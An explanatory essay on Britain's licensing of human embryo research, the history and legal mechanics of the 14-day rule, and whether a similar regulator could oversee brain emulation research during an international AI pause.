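# Embryo research licensing in Britain, the 14-day rule, and whether the model could govern brain emulation research

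## Embryo research, brain emulation and the idea of borrowing a regulator

Human embryo research is the study of embryos in the laboratory during the first days after fertilisation. Britain has allowed it under licence since the early 1990s, and one public body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), grants the licences. Nobody in Britain may keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, a limit many other countries have since adopted.

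Brain emulation is an attempt to copy how a particular brain works into a computer. Some of the people who want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI would like emulation research to continue in the meantime. Somebody would then have to tell acceptable projects from unacceptable ones, and the HFEA is a working example of a regulator that lets scientists do morally contested experiments up to a fixed point. Whether it is worth copying depends on how well the 14-day rule has held now that laboratories can keep embryos alive for longer, and on whether the same arrangement would work for software, which has no clear starting date and no natural stages of growth.

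### The first four weeks of an embryo

Biologists use the word "embryo" from fertilisation until eight weeks, and "fetus" after that. The fertilised egg divides repeatedly into a compact cluster of cells, each of which could still become any part of the embryo or of its supporting tissues, such as the placenta. The cells then form a hollow ball called the blastocyst. Its outer layer becomes much of the placenta, and some of the cells clumped inside it will form the body. Fertility clinics routinely keep embryos alive to this stage, for up to a week, in a nutrient fluid. This is called embryo culture.

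In a pregnancy, the embryo moves into the uterus during this first week and begins to implant in the lining on about day 6 or 7. At about day 14, a groove called the primitive streak appears. It establishes the embryo's symmetry and marks the start of gastrulation, the process in which a single layer of cells becomes three, each of which gives rise to different organs. The embryo still has no nervous system at this point. That begins to form later, when a strip of tissue folds into a hollow neural tube, which closes by about the end of the fourth week and becomes the brain and spinal cord.

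Researchers want to study living embryos because the alternatives have limits. An embryo inside the body is too small and too deep to watch. Scientists long relied on specimens from miscarriages and surgery. The Carnegie Collection, begun in the late 1800s, sorts such specimens into 23 stages covering the first eight weeks, but a preserved specimen shows only one moment of development. Mouse and monkey embryos develop and implant differently from human ones. Structures grown from stem cells can now resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days, but they generally lack other parts, including the region where the brain forms. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, concludes that none of these substitutes suits every scientific question.

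Work on living embryos led to IVF, embryo freezing and genetic testing before implantation. In July 2025 British researchers announced the birth of eight children apparently free of mitochondrial disease, after a treatment that scientists had first tested on embryos made for research. Much of what remains unknown happens close to the 14-day limit or after it. This includes gastrulation, and scientists suspect that errors during that stage cause some congenital defects.

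### The British arrangement

In Britain, research on a living human embryo is illegal without a licence from the HFEA. The HFEA licenses each project separately, and the team must show that the research serves one of eight purposes listed in the law (such as advancing infertility treatment or understanding miscarriage), that the experiment has a clear end, and that its records can be audited. Every project must stop culturing embryos at 14 days, or when the primitive streak appears if that comes sooner, and the HFEA cannot waive this limit. A scientist who carries on risks up to ten years in prison. In late 2025 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics counted only 18 licensed projects.

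The 14-day limit did little to restrict research when embryos in the lab died long before then. A few teams have since kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics has set up a review of whether the law should extend the limit.

### What a brain emulation is

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain from a detailed scan of it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs. An emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original brain, at some chosen level of physical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the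 diary, it would probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory, or say that there was none.

Making a brain emulation takes three kinds of work. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living animal. They then fix the brain chemically and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, which destroys it. They image every section and trace the neurons and their connections to produce a map called a connectome. Finally, they build a model from the map, tune it until it matches the recordings, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body to see whether it behaves like the original animal.

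Developers who train an AI system from scratch start with a network of adjustable numbers. An automated process alters these numbers, using enormous quantities of text or other data, until the output is good. No step involves measuring a brain. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) puts AI based loosely on the principles of the brain in a separate class from both emulation and AI built from the ground up. An emulation project could move into that class if its staff stopped copying a brain and started borrowing ideas from it.

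Current models cover the brains of worms and flies, and parts of larger brains. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human brain emulation is a few decades away.

### Why anyone would continue it during an AI pause

An AI pause is an agreed and enforced halt on building more capable AI systems. None is in force, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects AI smarter than people to cause human extinction unless governments intervene, has published a full draft agreement for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban large training runs, put AI chips under inspection and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially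 smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades.

Officials would struggle to know when it was safe to lift such a pause. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) reported a proposal from its researcher Nate Soares to avoid this problem by giving up on building general AI from scratch and pursuing whole-brain emulation or the enhancement of human intelligence instead. On this view, the risks would be far lower and success much easier to recognise. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also believe that people at their present level of ability should not try to align superhuman AI (to give it goals that are safe for humanity). They think people should first create smarter people, perhaps by emulating some, who could then take on the job. Many neuroscientists have more ordinary motives. Zanichelli and colleagues mention studying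 memory and decision-making, and testing psychiatric and neurological treatments faster.

There are serious doubts about the plan. The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the cost of running one emulated person at roughly $40,000 an hour. It also questions whether an emulation would be accurate enough. Drugs and small genetic differences change how people learn and feel, so a model with slightly wrong rules for how connections between neurons strengthen and fade might amount to a person permanently drunk or insane. Readers who debated MIRI's update online feared instead that an emulation might work too well. One argued that even the nicest human, raised to superhuman ability and left running for millions of subjective years, could destroy everyone else by accident.

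Yet the sceptical essay agrees with emulation's enthusiasts that the case for funding it is strongest in a world with a global moratorium on AI. The essay also estimates that superintelligent AI could produce a human emulation in about a year. A moratorium would rule out that help, so the research would be slower. Any regulator would need to last as long as the research, possibly for decades, and the HFEA has at least lasted that long.

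### Why it would need a regulator

The draft agreement relies mainly on controlling hardware. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of the number used to train GPT-4, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be housed in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of 16 H100s to that of a well-funded university laboratory.

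Emulation runs on the same chips. A model of an insect's nervous system fits on a single chip and would escape notice. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse model needs one or two terabytes of memory. That comes to between 13 and 25 H100s, which is around the limit. For a human, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a rough figure of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, or 600 to 2,500 times the limit. Inspectors would find human emulation because it would run in the kind of building that a pause exists to police.

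Counting operations would not settle the matter either, because the thresholds apply to training. An ordinary AI system is trained before it is used, but a brain learns as it runs. The same essay estimates that a human emulation would perform between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate it would pass the prohibited total in 12 to 39 days, and someone would have to decide whether to treat this as an illegal training run or as a person thinking.

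Emulation researchers and AI developers also have overlapping skills. Emulation researchers use neural networks to trace neurons through images, and they fit their models with software that adjusts parameters automatically, much as AI developers do. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. That is few enough to keep track of. The draft agreement would have officials interview researchers in areas next to the forbidden ones and monitor where they work.

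The draft does not fully settle what those researchers would be allowed to do. It permits research on specific applications, such as scientific discovery, that does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence. But in their notes, Scher and colleagues say the parties might restrict connectomics and brain-inspired AI if these fields seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. An international office would classify restricted research as either controlled, which could proceed under monitoring, or prohibited. It would probably have to judge emulation research one project at a time, as the HFEA does with embryo research.

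### Two harms that call for different limits

A regulator might want to prevent suffering in the emulated mind. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. In an example quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Nobody knows how to check whether software feels anything, so Sandberg, as BioEdge reports, suggests assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. A limit meant to prevent suffering would apply to the emulation itself, restricting which species is emulated, how much of the brain is included, how long the emulation runs and what is done to it. The 14-day rule is a limit of this kind, since it stops the work at a stage of development,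 however useful further results might be.

The other harm is that emulation research could give developers another way to build the AI that the pause forbids. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the simplest version of this argument. Before researchers can build a full emulation, they will partly understand how the brain produces intelligence, and if one of these partial understandings turns out to be powerful, AI developers will probably use it. A finished emulation would also allow distillation, in which engineers train a neural network to reproduce what the emulation does using less computing power.

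The pause itself would increase this danger. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes so little to AI progress. But that estimate assumes AI companies are free to pursue every other idea they have. Under a ban, findings about the brain would be much more useful to anyone trying to get round it. A limit meant to prevent this harm would have to govern what leaves the laboratory, such as published algorithms, recordings that could serve as training data, and copies of the model, regardless of whether the emulation can feel.

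A rule written to prevent emulations from suffering can easily miss the risk of spreading dangerous methods, and vice versa. A model of a small patch of cortex, too small to feel anything on most views, might reveal a learning rule of great value to AI developers, while a complete emulated mouse might suffer and teach them very little. A cap on the size of the emulated brain would block the mouse but allow the patch. The HFEA publishes a list of every project it licenses, which lets outsiders see what scientists are doing to embryos, but a detailed public record of emulation research could itself leak those methods. British embryo law does restrict both what scientists may do to an embryo, through the 14-day limit, and what it may become, through a separate ban on transferring a research embryo to a woman.

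## How Britain agreed on 14 days

The 14-day limit first appeared in an American report. In the 1970s, US regulations barred the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare from funding research on human IVF until an ethics board had advised on it, and in 1977 the department received an application. The next summer a woman in England gave birth to the first IVF baby, and the department's secretary asked the board to look at the whole subject. It held eleven public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters and statements.

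The US Ethics Advisory Board agreed in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) that a human embryo deserves "profound respect" but does not necessarily have the full rights of a person. It noted that many embryos die naturally (by one estimate it cited, only 37% of fertilised eggs end in a live birth) and concluded that some loss was acceptable in trying to help infertile couples. By "acceptable" it meant "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted", so its opponents did not have to concede anything. One of its conditions was that researchers stop when an embryo would normally finish implanting in the uterus, which it put at 14 days. Congress never made this limit law, but scientists still use it as a guide, according to the Baker Institute (2022), a policy institute at Rice University in Texas.

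### The Warnock committee

The British government set up an inquiry in 1982, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend "policies and safeguards" for new developments in fertilisation and embryology. Many of its members were not scientists. Warnock was "completely ignorant" about embryology, according to the Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab*, and depended on one member, the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, to explain it. Warnock (2017) later argued that the lay members were politically necessary because Parliament would never have permitted IVF or stem cell research if the ideas had come from scientists alone.

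Nearly 300 organisations and individuals in the field sent evidence, and the public sent 695 letters and submissions. In *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, Hammond-Browning (2015) reviewed the 97 surviving submissions on embryo research from organisations and counted 33 in favour, 36 against and 28 unclear or undecided. Some unexpected organisations were opposed, including the law faculty at Southampton, which wanted Parliament to ban the research outright, and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which objected partly because an embryo cannot consent.

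Most supporters wanted a limit but disagreed about where to put it. Glasgow's medical faculty wanted research to stop before implantation. A Scottish health board and the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh suggested 21 days. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG) thought 17 might be right. The Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds much British medical research, had recently issued guidelines with a limit of 14 days, and so had the British Medical Association. The Maternity Alliance, a campaigning charity, backed the MRC's limit, arguing that no neural development had happened by then. The committee was therefore choosing among limits that others had already proposed, and the two main medical bodies backed 14 days.

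The committee published its report in July 1984. Its members declined to say when life or personhood begins and instead asked "how it is right to treat the human embryo". They all agreed that the law should give the embryo some protection, but a majority thought research could still be allowed under strict conditions. A new public authority would license the work, nobody could transfer a research embryo to a woman, and keeping one alive past 14 days would be a crime. The report also recommended allowing scientists to create embryos specifically for research, which troubled even some of its supporters.

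Two of the dissents printed with the report concerned embryo research. In one, three members argued that it is wrong to create something with the potential to become a person and then deliberately destroy it. Nobody outside the committee knows exactly how the majority reached its view. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* points out that the government never published the evidence and that the committee never explained how it had weighed that evidence.

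### The reasons for 14 days

The main biological argument concerned individuation, the point at which an embryo becomes one definite individual. An early embryo can split into identical twins, but this normally can't happen once the primitive streak has formed, at about day 14. The report described the streak as the start of the embryo's individual development, and speakers in Parliament later made the connection with twins explicit, as the lawyer Jonathan Montgomery recounts in his introduction to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017). The committee left largely unstated the moral step that before this point there is no particular person for an experiment to harm.

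The philosopher John Harris thought the streak irrelevant. In a passage that Hammond-Browning quotes, he argued that if an embryo matters because it could become a person, it already has that potential before the streak appears. The streak only shows how many people there might be. This is a good objection to anyone who values embryos for their potential, since an embryo that could become two people hardly deserves less protection than an embryo that could become one. It has less force against someone who thinks an act can only be wrong if it wrongs a particular individual.

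A second argument concerned sentience, the capacity to feel. An embryo has no nervous system at 14 days, so it cannot feel pain. The committee recognised that someone who cared only about suffering might set the limit when the central nervous system begins to form, around day 22 or 23, or when it starts to function, a later point that nobody could date in 1984. They would probably then subtract a few days for safety. The RCOG reached its figure of 17 days by similar reasoning, because early neural development begins at about that time. Sentience therefore supports a limit somewhat later than 14 days, which leaves a margin of at least three days.

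Accounts differ on how much this second argument counted. Montgomery observes that the committee never explicitly used it to justify 14 days, although people have since read the report that way. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in a 2025 briefing on the ethics of the rule, lists both sentience and individuation as factors in the decision. Warnock's explanation in 2017 was closer to the sentience argument. She wrote that the committee had picked a number of days after which, as its members understood it, the embryo began to develop faster towards having a spinal cord and central nervous system.

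The remaining reason was practical. If the law had named a stage of development, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have replied that the embryo was developing unusually slowly, and each case would have needed an expert investigation. "But everyone can count up to 14," Warnock wrote, "and everyone can keep and examine records." An inspector can check a 14-day limit by counting from the date of fertilisation. The committee also wanted a precise figure "to allay public anxiety", and a number is easier to explain to the public than the primitive streak.

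### Whether the number is arbitrary

Several organisations that broadly welcomed the report disliked the limit, calling it "arbitrary", "restricting" or "rigid". The Association for Spina Bifida and Hydrocephalus wanted a more flexible limit. A committee of the RCOG wanted ministers to be able to change the figure without a new Act. The British Humanist Society opposed any legal limit. It argued that a limit that stopped work scientists could already do would obstruct legitimate research, while one beyond their current abilities would be set in ignorance of what later research might need.

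Warnock accepted part of the charge. She wrote that the committee had not picked the number at random, but that it could have picked a slightly different one. The three arguments for the limit constrain the number to different degrees. The practical argument works equally well for 10, 14 or 21, since days are easy to count. The argument from sentience allows anything up to about 17. The argument from individuation is much stricter, because a limit of 16 days would usually let an experiment run past the appearance of the streak. All three arguments allow a lower number, but that would have meant giving up research for no reason that the majority accepted. On these assumptions, 14 is roughly the highest number that satisfies all three arguments, which makes it less arbitrary than Warnock allowed. But someone who agrees with Harris about the streak will find little in the committee's reasoning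 to favour 14 over 17.

The American board also chose 14 days, but it based the limit on implantation. An embryo in a dish never implants in a uterus, so the event the board cited does not occur in the research it was limiting. The agreement between the two bodies is therefore better evidence that 14 days was an acceptable place to stop than that anything morally decisive happens then.

The 14-day limit was acceptable partly because scientists gave up little by agreeing to it. According to Warnock, nobody kept a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days until 2016, and most lasted three to five. In a background paper for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the lawyers Charlotte Elves and Sheelagh McGuinness ask whether people accepted the compromise only because nobody could breach it. The history doesn't answer that question, but it suggests that a limit is easier to agree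 on while research is still some way from reaching it. Brain emulation is at that stage now, at least for human brains.

### A line in the law and a change in the embryo

The committee's case for a limit depended on the claim that a law permitting embryo research needs a definite stopping point. It did not claim that an embryo becomes morally different on day 14, though much of the argument about the rule treats the two claims as one. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the members were clear that an embryo does not go from having no moral status to suddenly acquiring it at that point. Voting ages work in much the same way. Few people believe that anyone's judgement improves overnight on their eighteenth birthday, but election officials need a clear rule about who can vote.

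Montgomery points out that the law also protects embryos younger than 14 days, since the licensing requirement covers them. After day 14, the regulator can no longer weigh the value of a project against the respect due to the embryo. Only Parliament, not the regulator or the courts, can extend the period. Legislators can agree to these rules for different and even incompatible reasons.

The majority had its own moral view, though it never quite stated it. Hammond-Browning calls this view gradualist, meaning that an embryo's claim to protection grows as it develops. Of the submissions she read, only the one from the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis expressed it clearly, suggesting that an embryo's value might rise from zero to "infinity" between conception and birth. Gradualism explains why a law might allow experiments in the first days and forbid them later, but it gives no basis for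 choosing a particular day as the limit, because it treats no single day as special.

None of this persuaded people who believe that an embryo has full moral status from fertilisation. The Catholic bishops had told the committee that an embryo is not a potential human being but "a human being with potential". On that view, a 14-day limit only sets a maximum age for the victims. LIFE, an anti-abortion charity, attacked the majority and also called the dissenters' objections "woefully weak-kneed", because the dissenters had distanced themselves from strict principle. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute, prefers a bad limit to none. Its *Bioethicists Condemn Relaxation of 14-Day Embryo Experimentation Limit* opposes relaxing the limit but maintains that experiments on younger embryos are "already a grave injustice".

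Critics at the other extreme think that an early embryo has no more moral status than any other human cells. They object that the limit sacrifices useful knowledge to protect something that has no interests. They also complain that the committee avoided the real question. Harris called its approach "just an evasion", since nobody can say how it is right to treat an embryo without first deciding what sort of thing it is. *The "special status" of the human embryo in the United Kingdom* makes a related criticism, that officials justify the policy by the embryo's special status but this status has no evident effect on their decisions. The paper argues that, on Warnock's account, the phrase mainly accommodates the feelings of people who object to the research.

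Warnock was open about the politics of her committee's work. In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (1985), she wrote that there was no point recommending a law that Parliament would never pass or that nobody could enforce, and that a law binds everyone whatever their moral views. She said elsewhere that the committee's members disagreed about the basis of their moral views even where the views themselves coincided. Hammond-Browning doubts that the committee would have published anything if ministers had asked it to settle the embryo's moral status. A ruling either way could also have undermined the Abortion Act 1967, because full status from conception would have removed the basis for legal abortion, and no status until birth would have removed the reason for its time limits.

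Harris's criticism is fair as philosophy, but the committee had little chance of delivering what he asked for. The complaint from those who give the embryo full moral status is harder to answer, because they never agreed that the law should permit embryo research, even with a limit. They were eventually outvoted in Parliament, which took six years.

### Six years from report to law

The first reaction to the report was hostile. Most of the peers who spoke in the House of Lords on 31 October 1984 opposed embryo research, as did most of the MPs who spoke in the Commons three weeks later. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* describes how speakers borrowed the language of the abortion debate. The Earl of Halsbury called the research "murder in a moral sense", and Lord Rawlinson thought the report defective because it had failed to deal with the basic moral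 principle. Of the 101 written responses on embryo research that Hammond-Browning found, 49 clearly disagreed with the recommendations and 35 agreed.

In February 1985 Enoch Powell, by then an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which would have banned all experiments on embryos made by IVF. MPs backed it by 238 votes to 66. The 14-day limit had been public for seven months, but a clear limit on its own had persuaded very few of them. The bill failed because it was a private member's bill, for which the Commons sets aside very little time, and opponents delayed it until the time ran out.

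Shortly after the Lords debate, an MRC official drafted a memo proposing that the council set up a temporary licensing scheme with the RCOG. The two bodies created the Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985. At the time, no law restricted embryo research and many hospitals had no research ethics committee, so the authority provided most of the oversight that existed. It followed the Warnock recommendations, including the 14-day limit, visited centres before approving them, and published annual reports.

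Applicants had to explain why they could not get the same information from other species. According to *Species Choice and Model Use*, they also had to state an aim relevant to better contraception or to a clinical problem, such as infertility or genetic disease. The authority could not prosecute anyone or close a laboratory, but a scientist who ignored it risked their reputation and perhaps their funding. The scheme depended on researchers' wish to avoid a ban, which gave them a strong reason to behave well while Parliament was deciding.

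The prospect of a permanent regulator gave cautious organisations something to support. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which had opposed embryo research in 1983, wrote in December 1984 that its members could not agree and that somebody, preferably the proposed statutory authority, should quickly establish a mechanism for handling the ethical questions. At least two religious bodies, the Baptist Union and the Presbyterian Church in Ireland, moved the other way. They had been willing to consider research that benefited the embryo itself, but rejected all embryo research after reading the report.

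Meanwhile, campaigners for embryo research changed what the debate was about. Researchers sent out factsheets arguing that animals were no substitute for human embryos, because human reproduction is so different and repeated miscarriage is more common in humans. Progress, a campaign group of scientists, patients and sympathetic politicians, worked to build public support. Hardly anyone had mentioned genetic disease in the early debates, but by the end it was often the central topic of speeches in favour of research, as the sociologist Michael Mulkay found in a study that Hammond-Browning draws on.

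The best argument for embryo research came from a new technique, preimplantation genetic diagnosis. Doctors remove a cell from an IVF embryo, test its DNA, and transfer only embryos that appear free of a particular disease. The first version identified an embryo's sex. Some serious disorders carried on the X chromosome mostly affect boys, so a couple at risk could choose to have a girl. *Species Choice and Model Use* credits this achievement with winning over the public and dividing the opposition. MPs could now identify families who would benefit, whereas scientists in 1984 had mostly been able to offer the prospect of future knowledge. The technique was also awkward to oppose on anti-abortion grounds, because it allowed couples to avoid a pregnancy they might otherwise have ended.

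The government finally put a bill before Parliament in the 1989–90 session. Members had a free vote on whether to ban embryo research or permit it under licence. The Lords chose permission by 234 votes to 80 in February 1990, and the Commons followed on 23 April by 364 to 193. When members raised the possibility of experiments on embryos that could feel, ministers could reply that the 14-day limit ruled these out. The promise of a regulator also helped. *The embryo as moral work object* describes the creation of the HFEA as crucial to the Act's passage, because it made researchers answerable to the public.

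In an interview that BioEdge reprinted in part, Warnock said the 14-day cut-off was "the only reason it managed to get through Parliament". The votes suggest that she overstated its importance, since the same cut-off had failed to win MPs over in 1985. They also show that few opponents of the research changed their minds. Their vote in the Commons fell only from 238 to 193, with a general election in between, while the vote on the other side rose from 66 to 364. Only 304 MPs, fewer than half of the House, had voted on Powell's bill. The campaign probably succeeded mainly with those who had stayed away, and the limit gave them a form of research that they could vote for. The Act received royal assent in November 1990, and the HFEA took over licensing the following year.

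## What the statute forbids, permits and punishes

The 1990 Act divides what people might do with a human embryo into three groups. It bans a few acts outright, and the HFEA cannot license them. It allows many others only under licence. It leaves mostly unregulated anything that does not involve a live human embryo outside the body. Parliament rewrote much of the Act in 2008, but it has never changed the figure of 14 days.

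### Acts that no licence can authorise

Section 3, *Prohibitions in connection with embryos*, prevents any licence from authorising someone to keep or use an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared, or to place a human embryo in an animal. It also bans placing an embryo in a woman unless it is a "permitted embryo", meaning one made from an egg from a woman's ovaries and a sperm from a man's testes, with no altered DNA and no added cells. According to the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, this rules out pregnancies from cloned or genetically modified embryos, and from artificial eggs or sperm.

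An ordinary IVF embryo that scientists had only watched through a microscope would still meet that definition, but Parliament made it a condition of every research licence that embryos set aside for research be used only for research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics is therefore right that nobody may transfer a research embryo to a woman, but the penalty depends on the embryo. Transferring a genetically edited embryo carries up to ten years in prison. Transferring an unaltered one would probably count as using an embryo without a licence, which carries up to two years.

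### Acts that need a licence

Anything else a scientist might do with a live human embryo in the laboratory, including creating, keeping or using it, is illegal without a licence from the HFEA. The HFEA can grant licences only for treatment, non-medical fertility services such as supplying sperm, storage and research, so an artist could not get one to exhibit a living embryo.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 banned scientists from altering the genes of any cell in an embryo unless regulations allowed it, and ministers never made such regulations. Parliament dropped the ban in a 2008 Act, so the HFEA can now license a team to edit an embryo's genes, although nobody may start a pregnancy with that embryo. The same Act introduced licences for embryos that combine human and animal material, such as a human nucleus inside an animal egg. The 14-day limit applies to these embryos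 too.

### Acts the law leaves alone

Section 1, *Meaning of “embryo”, “gamete” and associated expressions*, defines an embryo as "a live human embryo" and limits the rules on keeping and using one to embryos outside the human body, so they do not cover an embryo in a pregnancy. Research on animal embryos needs a licence from the Home Office under a different Act. Whether a structure grown from stem cells counts as a live human embryo is harder to determine.

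Dead embryos fall outside the Act too. The law firm Bristows discussed a study, carried out partly in England, of a human embryo that had developed for 16 to 19 days. The researchers broke no embryo law because the embryo was not alive, and the Human Tissue Act 2004 applied instead. On that reasoning, the limit restricts how far a living embryo may develop, and a team that kills and preserves an embryo before the deadline can study the dead cells for as long as it likes.

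### How to count the 14 days

Under section 3, no licence can authorise "keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak". Subsection 4 provides that the streak "is to be taken to have appeared" no later than the end of a period of 14 days, which starts on the day someone begins creating the embryo and excludes "any time during which the embryo is stored". Summaries of the rule often describe two limits and add "whichever is earlier". Section 3 does not contain those words and sets only one limit, the streak, but the effect is the same. For mixed human and animal embryos, Parliament did write out both limits and made the earlier one binding.

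The day of creation counts as day 1. If scientists mix eggs and sperm at 3 p.m. on 1 June, the period ends at midnight at the end of 14 June, 13 days and 9 hours later. Embryologists usually call the day of fertilisation day 0, so their day 13 is the law's day 14, and a laboratory that confused the two could break the law by accident. The original Act started the count on "the day when the gametes [eggs and sperm] are mixed". The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* replaced this with the present wording, which also works for cloned embryos, which are made without mixing eggs and sperm.

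Time an embryo spends in storage does not count toward the 14-day limit. The Act defines storing as preserving an embryo by freezing "or in any other way". Fertility clinics depend on this exclusion because the limit applies to them as well as to researchers, and "keeping" an embryo includes keeping it in a freezer. Without the exclusion, a clinic would have to destroy every frozen embryo within two weeks of creating it.

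Suppose a laboratory creates an embryo on 1 June 2026, freezes it on 5 June, its fifth day, and thaws it on 5 June 2029. (The three-year gap is legal because an embryo stored only for research can stay frozen for up to ten years from the date of consent.) A cautious laboratory counts the day of freezing as a full day, which leaves nine of the 14 days, and counts the day of thawing as the sixth. The fourteenth day is then 13 June 2029, and culture must stop by the end of that day.

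A lawyer might argue for a slightly later deadline because the Act excludes "any time" in storage, which suggests counting in hours. If the laboratory froze and thawed the embryo at the same time of day, this would move the deadline to the end of 14 June, but it would be foolish to risk a prison sentence for the extra day.

### Why the law uses both a sign and a date

The Warnock committee's argument about individuation explains why the primitive streak is in the Act, but the streak has serious problems as a test for a criminal court. The prosecution would have to prove that a streak had appeared in a particular embryo and that the laboratory had kept the embryo alive afterwards. Somebody would need to have seen the streak or taken an image that showed it. Embryos in a dish do not always develop neatly, so experts might disagree about what the image showed. If the laboratory had taken no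 images and then destroyed the embryo, there might be no evidence.

To prove a breach of the 14-day limit, an inspector needs only the laboratory's records of when creation of the embryo began, when it entered and left storage, and when culture ended. If the embryo is still alive in an incubator on day 15, the inspector doesn't need a record of when culture ended. The embryo's stage of development makes no difference to proving this breach, which was the committee's practical reason for wanting a limit in days.

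A prosecutor may try to prove that the primitive streak appeared before the 14-day limit, for example on day 12, but a defendant may not try to prove that it had still not appeared on day 15. The biological test was worth keeping alongside the date because, with a date alone, a team could legally continue using an embryo that had formed its streak early, which the argument from individuation was supposed to prevent.

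The Act gives some protection to scientists who make honest mistakes. A person working under a licence has a defence if they can prove that they took all reasonable steps and "exercised all due diligence". This defence might well succeed for somebody who checked an embryo regularly from day 11 and missed a faint, early streak, but probably not for somebody who miscounted the days.

### The eight purposes and the two tests

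The HFEA can license research only for purposes that the law lists. The law listed five in 1990, and *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001* added three more.

| Permitted purpose today | First allowed |
|---|---|
| Learning about serious diseases and other serious medical conditions | 2001 |
| Developing treatments for them | 2001 |
| Learning what causes congenital diseases and conditions not already covered | 1990 |
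| Improving infertility treatment | 1990 |
| Learning what causes miscarriage | 1990 |
| Developing better contraception | 1990 |
| Finding ways to detect genetic abnormalities before implantation | 1990 |
| Learning how embryos develop | 2001 |

The original five permitted research purposes all concern reproduction or congenital disease. By 2000 scientists also wanted to use stem cells from embryos to study and treat illnesses in adults, and the 2001 regulations allowed this. The 2008 Act widened the list again by adding "other serious medical conditions" to serious diseases. The official notes give the example of nerve damage from an injury, which had not qualified because it is not a disease.

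The 2001 regulations also added research into how embryos develop to the list of permitted purposes. Scientists can learn something about development from almost any competent experiment on an embryo, so the list now excludes very little serious science. A company that wanted embryos for testing cosmetics, for example, would still find it difficult to get a licence.

A project has to pass two tests, which the HFEA's *Embryo research in the UK* (2011) calls the "intended purpose test" and the "necessity test". For the first, the HFEA must consider the work "necessary or desirable" for a purpose on the list. The word "desirable" makes this test fairly easy to pass. Basic research can also qualify if the HFEA thinks the knowledge may later help people to understand or treat serious conditions.

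The necessity test is stricter, because the HFEA must be satisfied that using embryos is necessary for the research, not just desirable. A study of miscarriage could easily pass the intended purpose test but fail the necessity test if mouse embryos or stem cells would answer the same question. To apply the two tests, the HFEA must decide whether the work serves a listed purpose and whether it needs embryos. Scientists can help answer these questions, and neither requires the HFEA to settle how much an embryo matters morally.

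### Offences and who may prosecute them

The longest prison sentences are mostly for acts that no licence could have authorised. A court can add a fine to any of these prison terms or impose a fine instead.

| Offence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Keeping or using an embryo past the limit, or placing one in an animal | 10 years |
| Placing a cloned, edited or otherwise non-permitted embryo in a woman | 10 years |
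| Creating, keeping or using a mixed human and animal embryo without a licence | 10 years |
| Creating, keeping or using any other human embryo without a licence | 2 years |
| Knowingly or recklessly giving false information to obtain a licence | 2 years |
| As a licence holder, paying or taking money for embryos without permission | 6 months |

Someone who experiments on a five-day embryo without a licence faces up to two years in prison, while a licensed scientist who keeps one alive on day 15 faces up to ten. Parliament evidently thought breaking the 14-day limit was much worse than working without a licence. Mixed embryos are an exception, since unlicensed work on them carries up to ten years even in the first few days.

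The defences differ in a similar way. A junior researcher who does unlicensed work on a supervisor's instructions has a defence if they can prove they reasonably believed that the supervisor was in charge under a licence and that the licence covered the work. This defence does not apply to the 14-day limit. A researcher whose supervisor tells them to keep an embryo going on day 15 would have to rely on the general defence of due diligence, which would be hard to prove because they could have counted the days.

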